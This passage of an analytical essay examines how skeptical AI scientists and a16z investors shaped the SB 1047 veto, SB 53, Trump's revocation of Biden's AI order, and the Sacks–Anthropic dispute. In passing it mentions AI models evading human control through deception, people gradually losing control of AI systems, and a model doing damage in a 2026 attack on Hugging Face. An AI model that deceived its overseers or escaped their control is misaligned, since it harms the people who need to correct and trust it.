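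Within three days, the state's Chamber of Commerce was repeating Li's warnings to its members (CalChamber, 2024). On August 15, eight of California's House Democrats, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quoted another writer's report that the representatives cited Li's article prominently.

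Pelosi opposed the bill the next day in a statement preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", referred readers to Li, whom she described as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", and linked to the article. Lovely pointed out that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter against the bill.

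Lofgren, however, had probably formed her view of AI safety before Li's article came out. Pelosi also linked to a letter of complaint that Lofgren had sent Wiener on August 7, only one day after the article. In it, Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

A later letter gives a better idea of Lofgren's sources. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly on August 19 and cited October 2023 congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims about language models. They also cited a paper that disputed sudden jumps in those models' abilities, and the Mozilla statement that LeCun, Ng and Narayanan had signed. They said they had relied heavily on the House Science Committee's expert staff, who routinely consulted academics and industry. Skeptical research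 had thus been reaching Congress through hearings and staff for more than nine months before Li's article, with much less publicity.

### The same arguments from investors

Li and a16z made the same arguments against the bill. On August 2, four days before her article appeared, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would burden start-ups, that its "kill switch" was excessive and that it favored closed models over open ones. The firm added that Chinese companies were catching up fast, a point Li did not make. Li also wrote of protecting "little tech", a phrase a16z had adopted as a campaign slogan the month before.

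The firm had also invested in World Labs, Li's start-up, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). Li mentioned neither company in her article. In The Guardian, Lovely accused her of having "parroted" a16z's misleading talking points.

The overlap doesn't show that Li took her views from a16z. Academics who study open-weight models had their own reasons to worry about any rule that might make companies stop releasing them, and Li had been urging Biden to spend more on public AI research. She might well have written the same article without a16z's investment. But the investment meant that the firm gained when people believed her, and readers who thought she was a disinterested professor didn't know that. The two also strengthened each other's influence, because a16z could spread an objection widely and Li could make it sound scientific, whereas it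 sounded self-interested coming from the firm.

After the veto, Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, thanked scientists and investors as members of one campaign. He credited Martin Casado, an a16z partner, with organizing the community, called LeCun "a powerful advocate for open research and open source", and thanked Li and her Stanford institute, "who connected with politicians". He also listed Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, among the influential investors. Ng was celebrating and had reason to be generous with credit, but he had inside knowledge of the campaign.

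Casado claimed a larger role. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado said venture capitalists are biased and should not lead the debate on regulation, but that on SB 1047 he "was actually driving the conversation". This is partly an admission against interest, though investors also like to be known for winning. Other evidence supports his claim. According to Lovely, a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, and one of its partners was the first to publish the House members' letter.

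Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall campaign in 2021, may have been a more powerful opponent than a16z, according to Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. Pelosi may also have had a family motive, because Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and her daughter reportedly did too. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a Politico article that the blogger meetrajeshwar reposted, reported that many people saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to weaken Wiener.

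### Did the scientists cause the veto?

The four tests give different results for Pelosi and Newsom. Pelosi issued her statement ten days after Li's article and cited it, so the case for Li's influence passes the timing and text tests. Pelosi had other possible reasons to oppose the bill, and she listed Lofgren and the House members before Li. Li at least supplied an argument and lent it her authority. It is impossible to tell whether Pelosi would have kept quiet without Li.

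The evidence that skeptical scientists influenced Newsom is weaker. He named no scientist in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, which resembles Ng's argument about applications. But an industry coalition had made much the same point to him in August, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), so the resemblance doesn't show that Newsom got the argument from Ng.

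Newsom also complained that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. Li and a16z, by contrast, had worried that the rules would reach small developers. Newsom rejected the skeptics' most sweeping claim, writing that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" looks like more promising evidence of the skeptical scientists' influence, and Ng quoted it with delight. But Lofgren and Eshoo had already complained that the bill lacked an "evidentiary basis". In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), Lofgren said she had asked in her letters for a framework based on empirical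 data. Newsom could have picked up the demand for evidence from her, from Li or from someone on his own staff.

The scientists meet the test of access more easily than any other. Li had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier that year, and on the day of the veto he announced that she would help lead a group to advise him on AI rules. But he would probably have vetoed the bill even if Li had written nothing, because donors, large companies and Pelosi all opposed it. Politico called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. He had used the same argument about competitiveness to resist a clampdown on self-driving trucks, a dispute that didn't involve superintelligence. That September he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and a close friend, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness."

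Eminent scientists also supported the bill. Bengio (2024) defended it in Fortune, which also carried Li's article, and Senator Scott Wiener's office publicized Bengio's and Hinton's support. Newsom could choose which experts to listen to, as Trump could a few months later.

### From the veto to SB 53

Li's effect on what followed is easier to see. Newsom asked his working group for "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models and their risks, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group's leaders included Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 thought it absurd to appoint Li, who had opposed the bill and had her own AI company. Li told Politico that if her position was a conflict of interest, so was that of the Big Tech leaders who had long had the most say. Her complaint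 about Big Tech was fair, but she still had a conflict of interest.

Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Matsui, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on developers that use enormous computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million, which answers much of the complaint about start-ups. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these developers must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be and mostly requires companies to explain what they are doing about such risks.

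The Legislature's findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) cite the working group's report as reflecting advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". The skeptics had helped replace liability and audits with disclosure, but California still regulated catastrophic risk, and a report that Li had helped lead became part of the official case for doing so. Li's own influence on the switch to disclosure is uncertain, because she had co-leaders and Wiener needed a milder bill anyway to get Newsom's signature.

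### What to look for in Washington

If skeptical scientists similarly influenced the Trump administration, some of the same kinds of evidence should exist. An official might have cited one of them by name before a decision, as Pelosi did, or cited their research in the footnotes of a letter or staff memo, as Lofgren and Eshoo did. The White House might have asked a skeptic to help write the old policy's replacement. Allies might have thanked particular scientists afterward for reaching particular politicians.

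Even with all of this, it would be hard to separate the scientists' influence from the investors', as it is in California, where Li and a16z wanted the same veto for much the same stated reasons. The most useful federal evidence would be a decision on which scientists and investors disagreed and the scientists won.

Federal officials' silence about skeptical scientists should also count as some evidence that the scientists did not drive their decisions. Pelosi had a reason to advertise Li's support, because a Stanford professor is a more respectable source than a donor. Federal officials who wanted to dismiss catastrophic risk could have gained in the same way from quoting a Turing Award winner. The inference is weaker for Trump than it would be for Pelosi, because his administration was in conflict with universities and may have seen less advantage in quoting professors.

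## The revocation of Biden's AI order

Trump's first decision on AI in his second term was to revoke Biden's AI order. A letter links LeCun, a leading skeptic, to the campaign against Biden's policy. a16z sent it to Biden on November 3, 2023, four days after he signed the order, to object to the order's treatment of open-weight models, and LeCun was one of the signers. A month later, Trump promised to cancel the order, but the reason he gave was censorship, not the treatment of open-weight models. That difference weakens the case that scientists and investors persuaded him, although the dates would fit.

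### What Biden ordered

The order was about 20,000 words long, most of them instructions to federal agencies. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI*, summarized the main instructions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and several departments had to define standards for developing AI safely. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, the labor secretary had to report on AI's effects on jobs, and the attorney general had to enforce existing civil rights laws against discrimination involving AI. Biden also offered researchers at least four new AI institutes and a pilot program to share computing power and data. Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) counted eight priorities, including privacy, consumer protection and international cooperation.

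The order dealt most directly with catastrophic risk by requiring companies training a "dual-use foundation model" to keep the government informed about the training and share the results of their red-team tests. Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay by the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quotes much of the definition. Such a model had tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was good at tasks that seriously threatened security or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The examples were helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order thus made loss of control, the danger LeCun found most absurd, a concern of federal policy.

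In practice the rule applied to very few companies. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical test, the rule covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the figure that California's legislators later used in SB 1047. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Meta's largest open-weight model when Biden signed the order was a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so that model required about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than 1% of the general threshold.

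$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

That is about 1/120 of the general threshold. Even the largest Llama model of 2024 took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, by Meta's figures, so Meta could have released it without coming under the rule.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents broad powers over private industry, to compel companies to report. Little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges worked, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The report also says Biden's worries about AI had grown after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue machine as the villain, so the skeptics' complaint about science fiction had some basis in his case.

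### Who objected to what

The skeptical scientists objected mainly to the reporting rule. Ng said he was "quite concerned about the reporting requirements for models over a certain size", and Le reports that Ng thought such requirements would hurt open-source developers and help the technology giants, which could afford to comply. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* reported that Ng had that same week accused large companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun made a similar accusation against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

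Investors agreed with them. Martin Casado of a16z told the Press Herald that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Companies that could afford to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations could presumably have afforded to report it. But the Commerce Department could lower the threshold later, so a start-up that expected to grow had some reason to worry.

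Conservative and libertarian groups were more interested in the president's powers. On the day Biden signed the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of "bureaucratic micro-management" at the start of a global race with China, according to Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group in the Koch political network. Two weeks later, the group's foundation demanded government records on why Biden had invoked emergency powers. Its announcement, *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), called AI "a reality, not an emergency".

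Republicans in Congress took up the same complaint. In December 2023, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told reporters that people in his party were concerned about the use of the Defense Production Act (Axios, 2023). A month later he told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. By then, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to cripple the reporting rule. The opening statement at a House hearing on the order in March 2024 combined the legal objection with warnings about China and stifling innovation.

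If skeptical scientists influenced the Republican case, they most likely did so through Rounds. Whether AI is an emergency depends partly on how dangerous it is, and Rounds had helped run the Senate's AI Insight Forum, where Ng believed the skeptics had won the argument. But Rounds also said that Congress hadn't written the Defense Production Act for this purpose, and he could have believed that even if he thought AI was extremely dangerous.

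The skeptics disagreed about the order. Narayanan, Kapoor and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani sorted the policies that might affect open AI into six categories and found that the order included provisions from all but one. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they called the result "good news on paper" but warned that much depended on the details. Alondra Nelson, like LeCun and Ng, signed the statement on openness that Mozilla published the day after the order, and she later condemned Trump for revoking the order. Someone who cared about open models could reasonably have wanted Biden to adjust the order and keep it.

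### The letter LeCun signed

The signers of the a16z letter were investors, company founders and academics. Besides LeCun and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, they included the economist Tyler Cowen, the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral, and the programmer John Carmack, who runs a start-up working toward human-level AI. Another signer was Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

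Their main complaint, according to Le, was that the phrase "dual-use foundation model" was so broad that small companies would have to report to the government, which only incumbents could afford to do. They said they would welcome a discussion with the administration about rules that left room for open-source AI. That was a milder request than asking Biden to withdraw the order, let alone asking a future president to revoke it.

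One claim in the letter was false. The signers noted that advocates of safety rules often call AI models "black boxes", because nobody can follow the logic behind their conclusions, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. If that had been true, it would have been a powerful argument against the order, because inspectors could have looked inside a model for dangerous intentions or hidden flaws, and there would have been much less need to make companies report how it behaved in tests.

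Researchers can read every number inside an open-weight model, but they mostly don't know what the numbers mean. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team studying this problem, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. His comment appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, written by campaigners who think advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Their opponents have conceded this point. Casado, who had made the same claim to the Senate's bipartisan forum, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

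An experiment from late 2024, a year after the letter, illustrates the state of the research. Language models often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which parts of a small model became active when it made this mistake, and found that some of them usually responded to dates, Bible verses or the September 11 attacks. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. This was impressive work, but it took specially built tools to trace one bug in one small model. The model was an open-weight one from Meta, so the letter's signers could have truthfully argued that open models help outsiders do this kind of research.

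LeCun was better placed than almost any other signer to notice the mistake. He may have signed without reading closely, as Carmack did, since people often sign open letters because they agree with the general idea. But his signature was valuable to a16z because readers would assume that a Turing Award winner had checked the technical parts. It lent scientific authority to a lobbying document that included a sentence researchers in his field knew to be wrong. The campaigners wrote that, as far as they knew, neither a16z nor any signer had contacted the American government to correct it.

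The mistake also helps trace the letter's influence. Many people independently think regulation burdens small companies, but hardly anyone would independently conclude that science had solved the black-box problem in 2023. If the black-box claim had appeared in a Trump speech or order, it would have been good evidence that someone near him had used the letter. It doesn't appear in the Republican platform or in either of Trump's January orders, but this is only slight evidence against the letter's influence, because a speechwriter could easily have left out a technical point.

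### The promise in Iowa

According to the *Washington Examiner*'s "Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI," Trump claimed at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's secretary of homeland security, had used AI to censor political speech. He then promised to cancel Biden's order and to ban "the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day back in office.

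The Associated Press later pointed out that the order didn't restrict speech. But it gave Mayorkas's department several jobs and called for standards for labeling AI-generated content. Republicans were already attacking federal funding for iVerify, a United Nations program that helps developing countries identify false information. To people who believed the government was using technology companies to silence conservatives, an order from Biden about AI would have sounded like another attempt to do so.

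By then the investors' objections had been public for a month and had reached the conservative press, so their letter came early enough to have influenced Trump. Two days after the letter, the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* (2023) called the order an early Christmas present for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and accused him of turning against open-source AI. Trump or his speechwriters could have read this. But the line about Altman would have suited a rally quite well, and Trump talked about Mayorkas instead, which suggests they may not have.

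Investors may have persuaded Trump privately, and he may then have picked the reason his audience would like best. Evidence about a16z at the time makes this less likely. In February 2024, Horowitz told Axios that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", and blamed his own firm for "not being in the conversation enough in the first round". He said the firm was preparing to donate in the coming elections. He was talking about the debate before Biden issued the order, so his remark doesn't rule out that the firm spoke to Trump's campaign in November 2023. Still, he described a firm that had only recently started to take Washington seriously, and he and Andreessen didn't announce their support for Trump until July 2024, more than seven months after the Iowa speech.

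### From the platform to the January orders

As the election approached, the official reasons for revoking the order grew to include innovation as well as free speech, which had been Trump's theme in Iowa. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that called the order "dangerous", according to AFP's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025). The party said the order hindered AI innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", and it promised development rooted in free speech and human flourishing instead.

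On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked the order along with dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later, he gave reasons specific to AI in Executive Order 14179. He complained of policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). He did not say which of Biden's policies were barriers. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. In an accompanying statement, the White House said Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and threatened American technological leadership.

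| Date | Occasion | Reasons given | Overlap with the a16z letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2023 | Trump's speech in Iowa | Censorship of Americans | None |
| July 2024 | Republican platform | Less innovation; "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Innovation, in general terms |
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation of the order | None specific to AI | None |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 and White House statement | Burdens on companies, ideological bias, American leadership | Burdens on companies, but nothing about small firms or open models |

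The overlap grew, as one would expect if technology investors gained influence in the party during 2024, but it never became very specific. The letter was entirely about open-weight models, which Trump did not mention in Executive Order 14179. The AI Action Plan featured them prominently that July, after officials had spent months taking advice. Trump also did not argue in January that catastrophic risk was unreal, although that argument was the skeptical scientists' most distinctive contribution and would have been an obvious reason to end a rule about dangerous models.

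By the time Trump revoked the order, the Biden administration had dealt with much of what worried the letter's signers. Biden had told the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, to study whether the government should restrict open-weight models. In July 2024 the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, though it wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act later. This was close to what LeCun and Ng had been asking for. If open models had been the main reason for revoking the order, the case for revoking it should have weakened that summer, but the Republican Party put the promise to revoke it in its platform that same summer.

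### Would the order have survived without the scientists?

Biden's AI order probably would not have survived under a Republican president. Sinofsky noted in November 2023 that Trump had reversed a batch of Barack Obama's executive orders on his first day in office, and that Biden had then done the same to Trump's. He thought this made executive orders a bad way to govern innovation. Anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted the revocation without knowing what any scientist thought of the order.

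The pattern has exceptions, though. Biden left Trump's 2019 order promoting AI research in force, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, observed that Biden's own AI order had developed themes from Trump's first term. Trump at first kept Biden's order on speeding up data center construction, which Biden had signed a week before leaving office, and revoked it only in July 2025, when he issued his own. When a reporter asked him about Biden's version that January, Trump didn't seem familiar with it but said it "sounds to me like it's something that I would like". His answer suggests that he judged these orders by their general subject, which makes it unlikely that he weighed the scientific arguments about a reporting threshold.

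Trump also gave up very little by revoking the 2023 order, because the reporting rule was the only major part still in operation. Even Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale and had come to Washington for the inauguration, seemed unsure what was wrong with the order. He called it too long, declined to name anything harmful in it, and said there were parts "that we strongly agree with".

Wang's lukewarm reaction and the position of the largest companies don't fit well with an explanation based on lobbying. AFP reported that the major developers of advanced models had supported the order, while smaller technology entrepreneurs, many of them Trump supporters, had opposed it. If lobbying explains the revocation, a group of investors and founders must have had more influence than Google and OpenAI. That is plausible, because they had backed the winning candidate. Their lobbying would explain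 why innovation entered the platform and why the White House complained about burdens on companies, but it doesn't easily explain Trump's remarks in Iowa.

Fear of China has the same weakness as an explanation, because Trump did not cite China when he first promised to revoke the order. Thierer had made the argument about China on the day Biden signed it, and Andreessen complained in the summer of 2024 that America would "hamstring" itself while "China lights up on this". Casado also made the argument, on behalf of a16z, in a podcast on how American policy had changed, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025). The episode's description lists China's rapid progress among the things that changed the debate. China was a real concern by January 2025, and "global AI dominance" became the stated aim of Executive Order 14179.

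Partisanship therefore best explains the revocation, with investors supplying better reasons later. Trump promised to cancel an opponent's order because he associated it with censorship. His party then added that the order hindered innovation and had a left-wing bias, and by January his staff could describe the decision in economic terms. The skeptical scientists may have helped them do so, since LeCun and Ng had made the claim that the reporting rule would stifle innovation sound more respectable, but there is no good evidence that they prompted Trump's promise.

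### Elon Musk's access

Elon Musk had the access to Trump that LeCun and Ng lacked, and he disagreed with them about catastrophic risk. He called for a moratorium on developing advanced AI in 2023, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a bill considerably stricter than Biden's order. By January 2025 he was one of Trump's closest advisers, and Invezz's *Why Donald Trump's AI plan is more complex than it seems* suggested that the new government's approach to AI might depend largely on his influence.

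Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Casado was only "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy at a conference in December 2024. Trump planned to scale back Biden's order, but one of the people close to him had supported SB 1047. Six weeks after the conference, Trump revoked the order.

There is no public record that Musk asked Trump to keep the order, and he had reasons not to. His company, xAI, was building large models and would have had to report on them once they crossed the order's threshold. He also disliked what he called "woke AI", meaning chatbots that reflect liberal biases, and may have been glad to see the order's provisions on discrimination go. If he did try to save the order, his failure is good evidence that access to Trump isn't enough. It also makes it harder to believe that Trump revoked the order because experts had convinced him AI was safe, since one of the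 people he listened to most had been warning for years that it wasn't.

Trump did what Musk wanted on AI bias. O'Brien and Parvini noted that the language of Executive Order 14179 was in line with Musk's complaints about it. The order did not include a requirement to report on dangerous models, though Musk's warnings about catastrophe would seem to support one.

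## Vance's Paris speech and the attack on "doomers"

Trump said too little about danger in his January orders to show whether anyone had persuaded him it was imaginary. Two of his officials said more. Vance gave a speech in Paris on February 11, 2025, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spent much of that year attacking people he called doomers. If either man got his opinions from LeCun, Ng or Li, it should show in what he said.

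### What Vance said in Paris

Vance told the summit that people were usually "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" about new technology, and that AI called for the opposite. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four aims, none of which was preventing accidents. He wanted to keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it create jobs for American workers. His sharpest remark about safety, that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing" about safety, came in a passage on power plants and factories.

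Vance named no AI scientist. According to the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), the people he mentioned included Emmanuel Macron, Narendra Modi, George Washington (because an image generator had drawn him as Black) and the Marquis de Lafayette, whose sword Vance had held the day before. He compared AI to the sword, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. Ng's comparison of AI to an electric motor makes nearly the same point, but so do most speeches against gun control, and Vance, a Republican from Ohio, probably didn't need to learn it from Ng.

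Vance also never claimed that AI couldn't escape human control. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and near the end he said that focusing on opportunity didn't mean dropping every safety concern. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *Emergency blog post*, from a Paris airport, that Vance might accept very light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. Brundage admitted he was reading between the lines, inferring this because Vance had belittled every other kind of risk. If he was right, Vance was open to rules on the one category of risk that LeCun and Ng dismissed, while rejecting concerns, such as bias, that Li and Narayanan thought deserved more attention.

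Vance's regulatory capture argument, which he made twice, was the part of the speech closest to anything the scientists had said. Early on he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a line quoted in R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Later he told the assembled leaders to be suspicious when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules. Ng had made the argument to defend open-source AI. Vance didn't mention open-source AI and worried instead about start-ups and about giant companies that might censor their users.

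His wording on start-ups is more revealing. He promised to keep "Big Tech, 'little tech,' and all other developers" on a level playing field, according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). "Little tech" was a16z's slogan. The firm also had a connection to Vance through Marc Andreessen, who had invested in Narya, the venture capital firm Vance co-founded before entering politics. The borrowed slogan doesn't prove that a16z shaped the policy, but nothing in the speech points nearly as specifically to any scientist.

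### Who made the capture argument first

The suspicion behind the argument dates back to at least 1971, when the economist George Stigler wrote that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People began applying the idea to advanced AI in earnest in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, warned that burdensome rules could keep out smaller companies. Marcus wanted an agency too, so he didn't think the argument meant that AI was safe.

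Andreessen combined the two ideas three weeks later in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used the economist Bruce Yandle's image of Baptists and bootleggers, who both wanted to ban the sale of alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for profit. Andreessen wrote that AI's Baptists sincerely feared catastrophe, while its bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of approved companies. He also argued that the idea of AI deciding to kill everyone was a category error, because AI was not alive and wanted nothing.

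In late October 2023, Ng and LeCun accused large AI companies of spreading fear, almost five months after Andreessen did. The scientists didn't originate the argument, though they may have reached it independently after watching the same hearings as everyone else. Ben Horowitz made the charge against Biden's order in February 2024. Vance made it as a senator that July, complaining at a hearing that executives of large technology companies talked up the dangers of AI and asked Congress to regulate quickly. By then he could have heard it from investors, scientists or other senators.

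Ng and LeCun made the technical claim much earlier. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Andreessen's remark that AI wants nothing is a cruder version of that argument.

The capture argument is incomplete without the technical claim, because a motive to exaggerate a danger doesn't prove that a company has exaggerated it. A drug maker that lobbies for strict tests on a rival's pills may be right that the pills are poisonous. A politician who wants to move from "Anthropic would profit from fear" to "the fear is baseless" needs somebody who understands the technology to call it baseless, and an investor in AI companies isn't very convincing in that role. LeCun and Ng were convincing, and by repeating the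 investors' argument they made it more respectable than the investors could have made it alone.

### Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

Sacks came closest to arguing about the technology itself in August 2025, when he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. He said the doomers had expected one company's model to start improving itself, outpace the rest and become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of roughly equal ability. Open-source models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and start-ups were building specialized products on top of the general models. People still had to supply context, write detailed prompts and check the results. Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero"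 when it came to setting their own objectives.

The evidence about competition counts against the scenario he described, but people who worry about catastrophe also have other scenarios in mind. Five evenly matched companies could each release a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, and close competition gives each a reason to rush its testing. A model can also do damage without choosing its own ultimate goal, as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

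Much of the post resembles LeCun's views, but Sacks borrowed wording from Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and former a16z partner. Srinivasan had called AI "middle-to-middle", meaning that it does the middle of a job while a person has to start it and check the result.

Sacks made the case again in an interview that a16z posted on November 3. The episode's page, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), advertised it as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook". This time he did appeal to a well-known AI researcher, but only on timing. In the transcript, StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks mentions that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently put human-level AI at least a decade away. Karpathy is not a skeptic in LeCun's sense, though. In the interview where he gave that estimate, Karpathy also said he expected people to gradually lose control and understanding of what AI systems were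 doing.

One of the podcast's hosts then praised Mark Zuckerberg for saying that "intelligence is not life", meaning that a model can reason well without having free will or aims of its own. LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, had argued along these lines for years, and the idea may well have passed from him through Zuckerberg to Sacks, the president's AI adviser. But it could also have come from Andreessen, who was on the podcast too and had published his own version in 2023. Sacks had known people like Andreessen for decades.

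### The quarrel with Anthropic

Sacks used the capture argument most aggressively against Anthropic. On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The next day Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI bills.

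Clark had written about a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures. On the a16z podcast, Sacks retold the story accurately but concluded that Clark was "basically admitting the fear is made up", which is the opposite of what Clark meant. Sacks didn't argue that Clark's actual view was wrong, though it may have been.

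Sacks had one better piece of evidence. He said a lawyer who heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech reported that Clark had admitted afterward that California's SB 53 was a stepping stone to requiring federal approval before companies release a model, and that frightening people was part of the plan. Sacks called this a smoking gun, but it is a secondhand account of a question-and-answer session, passed on by Clark's opponent. Even if it's accurate, the first admission shows only that Anthropic wanted stricter rules than SB 53, which someone who sincerely feared AI would also want.

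Clark replied that he found the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in a public statement on October 21 that SB 53's revenue threshold spared smaller companies. He said that tens of thousands of start-ups used Anthropic's models and that harming them would make no sense. He also listed policies on which his company agreed with Trump.

The exemption is Amodei's best point, since a company trying to crush small rivals would not want them exempted. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a start-up that succeeds may eventually cross the threshold, and Sacks was more worried about the licensing he thought would come next. Still, Brundage had observed in February that executives had little to gain from raising the alarm about catastrophe under this administration, yet kept doing it. By October Anthropic's warnings had earned it the hostility of the White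 House, which makes it less likely that they were a sophisticated strategy.

The two sides had been fighting for months about other issues, none of which concerned whether AI could cause human extinction. Amodei had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws as "too blunt", and he was absent from a dinner that Trump gave for technology executives in September, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Anthropic had also reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, relayed a report that officials resented the company for hiring several of Biden's AI staff.

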